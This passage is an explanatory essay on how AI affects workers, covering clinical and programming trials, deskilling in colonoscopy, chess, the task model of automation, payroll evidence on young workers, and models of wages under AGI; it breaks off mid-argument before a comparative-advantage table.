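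Real clinics are a harder test than written cases. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI that checked their notes as they wrote. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The officers with AI wrote better notes and more suitable treatment plans, at a cost of about four US cents per patient.

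Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. The officers followed it fully in 20 percent and partly in 57 percent. The experts judged the officers' responses unjustified in 72 percent of cases. The trial tested the advice as busy people actually use it, which is how it would reach most patients. It doesn't show that the AI should have treated the patients, since the AI never examined anyone.

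### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge whether AI is helping them. In 2025 METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software that most of them had known for years. METR randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

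These programmers knew things the AI didn't, so the first condition held. But they spent more time prompting, waiting and repairing the AI's code than they saved by using it. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial seemed to be about 18 percent faster with AI, though the margin of error included zero. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. The change is consistent with better tools, but the follow-up can't establish how much they improved.

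### Tools built to replace people

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Autor, an economist at MIT, and Manyika, a senior executive at Google, blame some of these failures on how developers design their tools. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, which don't need an expert user, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useless without one. AI can be either, but not both at once in the same task. They argue that a tool that tries to automate a task and falls short also makes a poor collaborator, because it takes over the work until it fails and then leaves the expert little to work with.

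One of their examples is CheXpert, a system that reads chest X-rays. It did better than two-thirds of the radiologists in a 2024 study at MIT, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They often overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. CheXpert had no access to patients' histories, and radiologists could not question its reasoning, so when they disagreed with it, they could only choose between its judgment and their own.

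Autor and Manyika's second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the startled crew, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, stalled an aircraft that was otherwise sound. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows the pilot direction, pitch and speed together. The pilot keeps flying while using the display, so doesn't have to take over if it fails. Airlines have had fewer damaged tails and tyres when pilots land with it than when the aircraft lands itself.

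A Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women suggests that radiologists can do better when the work is divided well between them and AI. AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, and it also marked suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with the usual two readers, while the reading work fell by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. The trial did not test AI alone, so it shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but not whether they did better than AI would have on its own.

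Autor and Manyika's argument applies to automation that doesn't quite work. They admit that people shouldn't collaborate with automation that does work, such as a lift. In 2025 they expected that AI would be unable to take over whole expert jobs for most of the next decade, and their advice depends heavily on that forecast. If it is wrong for radiology, the best tool for reading scans may be one that works without a radiologist.

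### Losing the skill

A person who relies on AI may also become worse at catching its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In two randomised trials, software that highlights possible adenomas on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one, from 40 to 55 percent in the first and from 20 to 29 percent in the second.

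Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and in 22.4 percent in the three months after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

The study compared two periods and had no control group, so differences in patients or season may have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last or whether practice would restore it. The doctors may instead have kept their skill but paid less attention because they had grown used to relying on the software. In the summer of 2026, Sánchez searched for later work and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI routinely.

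Two smaller experiments make the worry more plausible, because both show people becoming less vigilant when they think an AI is also checking the scans. In the first, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same scans with and without AI. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. In the second, 27 radiologists read mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a real clinic would see, so they show that people are vulnerable to such errors but not how often the errors would cause harm.

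Losing some unaided skill can be a reasonable tradeoff. If the software adds 9 percentage points to detection when it is on, and relying on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, patients gain overall as long as doctors use it in more than 40 percent of procedures. This very rough estimate assumes that the loss of skill doesn't also lower detection when the software is on. The loss is more serious for the claim that AI amplifies people, because the skill that fades is the one that lets a person overrule the AI. If the accuracy of the person in the worked case fell from 80 to 70 percent, they would have to choose correctly in more than 79 percent of disagreements, instead of 69, to improve on the AI alone.

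### What happened in chess

Chess players have had decades to work with machines that outplay them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed the tactical errors that usually separated the two players.

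In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They had learned which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method of working with machines could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong player who used a computer with a worse method. People who hoped for partnership with AI quoted him for years afterwards.

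People working with chess programs kept an advantage over programs alone for perhaps twenty years after Deep Blue. By about 2017, unaided programs were finishing at the top of freestyle events, and a person who overruled one was more likely to make its move worse than better. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers and take days over a move, nearly every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. Kasparov's amateurs had been useful because programs still had weaknesses that a careful person could recognise, but later programs lacked most of those weaknesses.

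Chess is unusually easy to automate completely because it has fixed rules, a clear winner and no facts that only one side can see. But the arithmetic behind the change applies to other tasks too. In the next table, the person's accuracy stays at 80 percent while the AI's improves, and their errors are still independent.

| AI's accuracy | Questions in 100 on which only the person is right | Share of disagreements the person must get right |
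|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 50% |
| 90% | 8 | 69% |
| 95% | 4 | 83% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 96% |

As the AI improves, the person has less to add and needs better judgement to add it.

### Better partners or fewer of them

Better interfaces and training could bring human-AI pairs closer to their best possible performance. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71 percent with a language model and 43 percent without one. But training may not protect doctors against bad advice. In another trial, 44 doctors completed 20 hours of instruction in AI, and those who then received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned worse than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it did not measure the effect of the training.

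The form of the advice has mixed effects. In a radiology trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, neither the model's ordinary answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved accuracy compared with no advice. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 pooled study, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations from newer models may be more useful, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

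A more promising idea is to ask people only for what the AI lacks. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split hard questions into parts, answer the parts it was confident about and pass the rest to a person. On the small set of questions where the model was least sure, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points when the task was to understand a long text, but did not raise it when the task was to detect deception. Shi and colleagues tried a similar method, but in one test set the AI had already filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people were again mostly reviewing its work.

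Narayanan treats the uncertainty as a bet. Someone who expects AI to replace people may decide to make money quickly and stop learning. If AI turns out to amplify people instead, he argues, that person will have wasted the best time in history to build skills. Continuing to learn is sensible for anyone who can afford it, but the table suggests that the choice of skills matters. Skill at answering the questions that AI answers will lose value as AI improves, however good the person becomes.

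Two kinds of human contribution should last longer. People hold information that no system has recorded, such as what a patient was too embarrassed to write on a form, though companies can try to collect more of it. People also have preferences. Whether a cancer patient should accept six weeks of sickness for a small chance of another year depends only on what the patient wants. An AI might predict the choice well, but most patients would still want to make it themselves. Neither contribution necessarily takes up much of a working day.

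Even when a person improves on the AI's results, the improvement has to be worth the cost of their time. The person in the table must answer all 100 questions to find out where they disagree with the AI, which takes nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a person with perfect judgement would correct 8 errors, or one for every two hours of work. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, correcting one error would take about 21 hours. A hospital might pay for that much work to catch a missed cancer, but a shop would not pay for it to improve a product description.

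## How automation changes the demand for workers

A shop that automates the checking of its product descriptions won't necessarily need fewer workers. If cheaper descriptions let it list ten times as many products, it may need more people to pack orders and handle returns. Economists study such cases with the task model, in which a job is a bundle of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever cost less. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version in papers from 2018 onwards.

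In one economic model, technology affects workers in three ways. It displaces people from the tasks that machines take over. It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. And it sometimes creates new tasks that people do better than machines, at least at first.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and customers always spend the same share of their money on each. Workers' share of income then equals the share of tasks they do. If people do 60 tasks and total income is $1,000 a day, workers earn $600 in total, or $60 each if there are ten of them.

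| What happens | Tasks people do | Total income | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | $1,000 | $60.00 |
| Machines take 6 tasks, output rises 5% | 54 | $1,050 | $56.70 |
| Machines take 6 tasks, output rises 20% | 54 | $1,200 | $64.80 |
| Output rises 5%, and 6 new tasks for people replace 6 machine tasks | 60 | $1,050 | $63.00 |

If workers lose six of their 60 tasks, wages fall unless output rises by more than 11 percent (60/54). Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about "so-so" technologies, such as self-checkout tills, which are just good enough to replace people but barely raise output. An excellent machine can be better for wages than a mediocre one as long as enough tasks remain for people, which would not be the case if AI could do every task.

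*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes the three effects since the Industrial Revolution. In Britain, weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. In American manufacturing, workers received 74 percent of value added in 1981 and 46 percent in 2016. Yet workers' share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century. In 2020, workers' share of income was 60.5 percent in North America and 43.4 percent in North Africa, where firms have automated far less.

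Acemoglu and his co-authors think new tasks explain most of this. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work often went to people other than those the machines had displaced. After 1980, machines mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and required more education. Those machines also couldn't learn new tasks by themselves. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people do, employers may never hire people to do some of those tasks.

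### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories, all of which raise output per hour.

| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | About the same |
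| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics and ethernet need specialist installers | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter lets a technician take a reading that used to need a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |

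Their reasoning depends on the scarcity of people who can do a job. An American crossing guard earns about $40,000 a year and an air traffic controller about $145,000, although both keep traffic from colliding. Almost any adult can learn the crossing guard's job in three days, but the controller needs years of training.

A better cable stripper lets each electrician install more cable, but the price of installation may then drop, so electricians' earnings could rise or fall. The robot makes the electrician's knowledge unnecessary. The oximeter helps technicians but somewhat hurts the people who used to draw and analyse the blood, much as the support assistant helped novices and reduced the experts' advantage. Only new tasks create demand for knowledge that hardly anyone has yet, so they don't reduce the value of anyone's existing skills. For this reason, Acemoglu and his co-authors call only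 this category "unambiguously pro-worker".

Three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate how automation can change the demand for workers. One gives such detailed instructions that anyone with a screwdriver can follow them. Mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them, because the airlines would no longer need trained people. Another suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder problems but may face more competition from novices. A third teaches mechanics to repair spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to compete with.

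Acemoglu and his co-authors admit that tools like the third may be rare. The workers it trains will also become the established ones, and a later version could make it easier for newcomers to compete with them. New work doesn't always pay well, either. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. The three economists consider these jobs closer to more of the old work than to new work, because the skills were easy to find. By their definition, a new task helps workers only if it needs a scarce ability, and scarcity depends on the labour market as well as on the tool.

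### How much more people buy

Cheaper production creates jobs only if customers respond. Economists measure their response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose labour is a firm's only cost, competition keeps its price equal to that cost, and AI cuts the labour needed for each unit by 40 percent. The price falls to 0.6 of its old level. If the elasticity is ε, customers buy 0.6^(−ε) times as much, and each unit needs 0.6 times as much labour, so employment changes by the factor

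0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 0.6^(1 − ε)

The table starts from 100 workers who make 100 units.

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 | −23% |
| 1 | 167 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 278 | 167 | +67% |

At the translation agency that grew from ten translators to fifteen, the software halved the labour needed per word and orders tripled. If the price per word also halved, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.6.

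Automation is less likely to increase employment when labour is only part of the cost, as it usually is. If labour is half the cost and other costs stay the same, using 40 percent less labour per unit lowers the price by only 20 percent. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, sales rise by 56 percent and employment falls by about 6 percent, whereas it would rise by 67 percent if labour were the only cost. With labour at half the cost, employment would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.3. If the firm or its AI supplier keeps the saving, the price doesn't fall and customers have no reason to buy more.

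Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues against the idea that developers could choose to build AI that augments workers. He argues that whether a technology automates or augments work tells us what happens to jobs only if the rest of the economy stays fixed. Fertiliser seems to augment farm workers, because it raises the harvest without taking over any of their tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

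His other cases, taken from an essay by David Oks, concern bank tellers. Cash machines took over part of the tellers' work, but they also increased demand for bank branches, which helped teller employment. Teller jobs disappeared after the iPhone, which was not designed to imitate a teller, made mobile banking possible and people needed branches less. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the phone made a substitute for the branch more attractive without changing how much labour a branch needed.

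Tadepalli also criticises one of the economists' examples, a search tool that helps American patent examiners find earlier inventions. Acemoglu and his co-authors tentatively count it as pro-worker because examiners could use the time saved to make deeper comparisons. They add that the tool might just save labour if examiners only worked faster. Tadepalli replies that the patent office might then hire fewer examiners, and that nobody could tell from the software whether it would.

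The three economists could answer that they already describe the effect of better tools as uncertain, partly because prices change. Tadepalli acknowledges this and says his objection is to their rhetoric. The economists could also reply that he discusses the number of jobs, while they define pro-worker technology by the value of expertise. Strong demand for flights might create more jobs for mechanics who only follow instructions, but it would not restore the pay mechanics earned for scarce knowledge.

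When farms need fewer people, workers can move to other industries, and the demand for food mainly determines how many have to move. In the task model, workers' share of total income depends on how many tasks people still do across the economy. That share would be more likely to fall if, as Amodei fears, AI improved too fast for displaced workers to find other work.

Tadepalli is right that nobody can establish that a tool is good for workers by inspecting it, but the technology matters a great deal when it does nearly all the work. Suppose labour is 80 percent of the cost of a product, the other 20 percent of the cost cannot fall, and the elasticity is 2. The table again starts from 100 workers and 100 units.

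| Fall in labour per unit | Price (before: 100) | Units sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68 | 216 | 130 |
| 75% | 40 | 625 | 156 |
| 90% | 28 | 1,276 | 128 |
| 99% | 21 | 2,311 | 23 |

Employment grows for a long time and then collapses, because the product's price can't fall below the cost of everything other than labour. An industry could therefore add workers through years of automation and still lose most of them when the last tasks are automated.

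### The step that remains

In "O-Ring Automation" (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto argue that when one bad step can ruin a whole product, automating some steps can make the remaining ones more valuable. Economists call this kind of production an O-ring process, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Suppose a translation is usable only if four steps go right: drafting, checking terms, revising and proofreading. A translator gets each one right 90 percent of the time, so 66 percent of her translations are usable (0.9⁴). AI then takes over drafting and checking terms, and gets each right 99 percent of the time. The translator has twice as long for the other two steps and gets each right 95 percent of the time, so 88 percent of the translations are usable. Before, one more percentage point of accuracy at revising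 would have raised the share of usable translations by 0.73 points. Now it would raise it by 0.93, because errors in the other steps are less likely to make a translation unusable.

Her care is worth about 28 percent more to the client, and her pay could rise with it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that researchers overstate displacement when they estimate it by counting the tasks in a job that AI could do. A job in which AI can do half the tasks may not lose half its workers. They also expect automation to come in jumps, since automating one step may not be profitable until the firm automates several others.

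The argument holds only if people still do some remaining step better than AI, and if not everyone can do that step. If AI does the accurate drafting and a person only pastes the text into a website, the pay will be low because many people can do that. AI could also take over the remaining step. Many companies now expect people to coordinate AI agents. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, economists at Google DeepMind published an essay in October 2026 on what would happen if agents learned to coordinate themselves. In their model's example, people who only coordinated would lose their jobs, while specialists would keep working wherever they were still better than the machines.

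Automating one person's task can also augment someone else, as it did for the hotel owner. Gans and Goldfarb make this point with their colleague Ajay Agrawal in "The Turing Transformation". Navigation software automated the knowledge of streets that taxi drivers had spent years acquiring and let millions of other people drive passengers. Acemoglu and his co-authors report that the number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. They attribute both changes largely to ride-hailing apps, which also removed the need for a taxi licence.

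A reader of Tadepalli's essay mentions typists. Word processors made them faster, but the typing pool later disappeared, presumably because the people who used to hand work to the typists could now type it themselves. Self-driving taxis would go further and replace the new drivers too.

### The gap for young workers

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a study from August 2025, follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how many of their tasks a language model could take on.

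They find no widespread loss of jobs. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

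Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay changed little, but this excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's use of Claude to automate work. Use that complemented workers had no clear link to employment growth among the youngest and was linked to small gains for workers over 40.

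The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and helps those who have learned from experience. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the records can't show that AI caused the pattern. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. However, the boom had already reversed by November 2022, and the most exposed occupations then fell to about 17 percentage points below their earlier position.

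Education is harder to account for. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at graduates' work, in which case adjusting for education removes part of its effect. The two figures are best read as a range.

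The sample may also not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, that most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction, but now depend more on the choice of method. The payroll data are therefore stronger evidence about young workers at ADP's clients than about young Americans in general.

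### Remote work as a rival explanation

Young people may be losing out on jobs because managers work from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Remote work makes supervision harder and slows learning on the job, so firms have a reason to prefer experienced people. Remote work is also common in occupations that AI affects, such as software development and consulting.

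When Lambert and Schindler tested remote work and AI as separate explanations, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors.

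The timing partly supports those who doubt that AI explains the fall in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that studies of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain also date the effects from 2022.

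Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) describes an analysis of American survey data from 2012 to mid-2026. New workers in occupations where remote work is common earned about 1.8 percent less an hour, and exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect. The researcher relied mainly on the three years when remote work had spread but AI had not, so his evidence that remote work came first is stronger than his evidence about AI's later effects.

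Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted their own data for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure. They still found a gap of 15 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, compared with 18 without the adjustment. When they copied the rival method as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted fewer young hires. One team uses payrolls and the other uses CVs, and they define a junior worker differently, so neither result is conclusive.

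Lambert and Schindler say their findings concern only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025 and don't rule out strong effects of AI. The gap in the payroll data kept widening until June 2026. The shift to remote work mostly happened in 2020 and 2021, so it is harder for it to explain this widening unless firms were slow to adjust. The explanations may also overlap, because remote work may have turned junior jobs into separate, written assignments, which Forked Lightning argues made them easier for AI to take over.

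### What workers report in Denmark

Exposure measures estimate what AI could do in an occupation but provide little information about how workers there use it. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had had little effect on earnings or hours, although workers reported being more productive.

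Humlum and Vestergaard's study is a useful check on claims that AI was already transforming work by 2024. It can't show the effects of later, more capable systems, and its survey of people with jobs may miss those whom firms didn't hire. Its Danish setting also limits what it implies about junior workers in the United States. The paper's first title was "Large language models, small labor market effects". *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 revision whose title refers to "early labor market transformation", so the first version's result may not be their final conclusion.

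*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to these models and that unemployment there hardly changed. This doesn't contradict a fall in junior hiring. If a firm stops recruiting beginners, average earnings can rise because the remaining staff are more experienced.

### How people use AI, and what firms do

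Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user works on it with the model. In February 2025, 57 percent were augmentation and 43 percent automation. By September 2025 automation was slightly ahead, at 49 percent to 47, and it made up 77 percent of use by businesses that had connected Claude to their own software. In the January 2026 report, augmentation was ahead again on Claude's consumer service, at 52 percent to 45.

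The business figure is probably more informative, because a company that builds Claude into its software usually wants the work done without a person in the conversation. But none of these shares measures the number of jobs. When the hotel owner pastes in a page and gets back a translation, the index would probably record automation, though she has never employed a translator. It would record augmentation when a translator revises a draft with Claude's help, even if her agency needs only half as many translators as a result. Claude also sorts the uses into these categories itself, and its users are not typical of all workers.

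Employers also report that hiring changes first, which matches the payroll data. Infobae describes an Anthropic survey, published in November 2026, of 58 American companies that use its products. Only two had eliminated a post because of AI, but two in three had slowed hiring and nine had cut outside suppliers of routine tasks. The sample is small and consists of Anthropic's customers, but it shows how a company can avoid dismissals while applicants, or a supplier's staff in another country, bear the loss.

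Microsoft announced a voluntary exit programme on 26 October 2026, according to Sözcü's *Dev şirketten şok karar! 60 bin çalışanına tazminatlı ayrılık teklifi*. Mint's *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 staff* reports that about 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada, Britain and India were eligible, and that Microsoft expected fewer than 5 percent to accept. That would be fewer than 3,000 departures from a workforce of about 223,000. The offer followed more than 15,000 job cuts in 2025 and about 4,800 in July 2026.

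Microsoft has not directly described the programme as an AI job cut, according to Mint's *Plenty of opportunity, but*. In November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the offer as a way to give employees a choice about their careers as work changes. He described a team of 11 developers as his model. They direct AI agents, which do most of the coding. He said he wanted Microsoft's 200,000 people to flourish and even grow in number, but "configured in different ways".

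The programme shows that a large employer expects many jobs to change, but it does not show how many tasks AI has taken over. Microsoft had another reason to save on pay, since its spending on property and equipment rose from $64.6 billion to $115.9 billion in a year. If teams of 11 can build what used to take many more people, the number of developers Microsoft needs will depend on how much more software its customers buy.

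## What people would earn if AI could do every job

Microsoft still needs its 11 developers because somebody has to direct the agents. The claim that AGI would amplify people is hardest to defend if AI could also do the directing and every other paid job. Most definitions of AGI don't require this, but the OpenAI Charter's "most economically valuable work" comes close.

New tasks protected workers in the past because people could do them and machines couldn't. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why AGI would end this protection. They break jobs into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory, reading a student's expression or deciding whether a draft is good enough. A new job only combines these tasks in a new way. Writing prompts for chatbots, for example, means deciding what one wants, typing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try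 again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed. An AI that could do every small task could therefore do any new job as soon as somebody invented it.

### When the tasks run out

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute, or processing capacity, a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. If the limited capacity of human brains means there is a limit to how much compute any human task requires, machines will eventually be able to do them all. If there is no such limit, people may always have some work to do.

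Wages can fall long before machines reach the end. Suppose an economy has K machines and L workers, either of which produces one unit an hour at any task it can do. Machines can do a share a of the tasks. Workers earn more than machines only while they are scarcer, which requires

K / a > L / (1 − a)

With ten machines per worker, this holds until machines can do 91 percent of tasks (10/11). If the tasks depend on one another fairly strongly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output and the hourly wage up to that point are

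Output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

Wage = ((1 − a) × output / L)²

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation raises pay, because plentiful machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once about 70 percent of tasks are automated, workers crowd into so few tasks that each task is worth less. Wages then fall by nearly four-fifths from their peak, until a worker earns the same as a machine, while output keeps growing.

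More machines would postpone the fall in wages, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. In one of their simulations, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them, and wages rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year. If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three, and the economy then grows by 18 percent a year without raising them.

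In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves many harder tasks still to be automated. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has made workers scarce again. So wages can collapse even if AI can't do everything. The figures of 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The simulations show what would follow from such a pace, but they aren't evidence that it will happen.

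If the model adds an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, workers eventually lose their advantage even when the list of tasks never ends. But if it adds AI that automates research, better technology can raise the return on both machines and workers, so wages may grow again after the collapse.

### The three-dollar ceiling

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a different way. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Controlling a robot counts as using compute. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or the arts. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do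 some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

In the long run, a worker's pay can't exceed

value of a unit of compute × units of compute that AI needs for the same work

If $3 of compute can do an hour of a lawyer's work, no buyer will pay a lawyer more than $3 for that hour, however long she trained. The limit also applies to work that AI isn't doing, because buyers would switch to AI if people charged more. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because compute is limited and a lawyer who drafts contracts frees some of it for other uses, such as designing drugs.

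As compute grows, workers' share of income shrinks even if their pay holds steady. If Q is the world's compute and H is the compute that could replace everyone's work, workers' share of income is at most H/(Q + H). That limit is half when Q equals H, 10 percent when Q is 9 times H, and 1 percent when Q is 99 times H.

The world's compute might take a while to match that of human brains. The world had compute for about 10²² operations a second in 2025, according to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which extends Restrepo's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 8,000 times as much computing power as the world had in 2025, so compute would have to double 13 times to catch up. This comparison is crude, because AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain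 to do the same work.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more there. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

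The guarantee covers only wages as a whole, so a lawyer could lose most of her income while other people gained. It also compares AGI with an economy that had no compute at all, whereas today's workers already earn more because of machines. In the table, the wage under full automation is no lower than the wage without machines, but it is far below the peak of 4.7. To get the peak wage back, workers would need the old machines in their zone, but the machines' owners could earn more outside it. The combined income of workers and owners can't fall, and it rises from 7.2 to 11 per worker while the wage drops.

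### A job, but perhaps not a living

Economists often respond to the fear of total automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because that country's time is limited. The same should hold for people and AI as long as compute is limited.

Suppose an hour of compute costs $15 and produces either 20 reports or 10 lessons. A teacher produces one report or two lessons in an hour. She is slower at both, but an hour of her teaching saves 12 minutes of compute, worth $3, while an hour of her writing saves only 3 minutes, worth 75 cents. She should therefore teach and let AI write the reports. The table shows what happens as AI improves, first at lessons and then at reports, while compute still costs $15 an hour.

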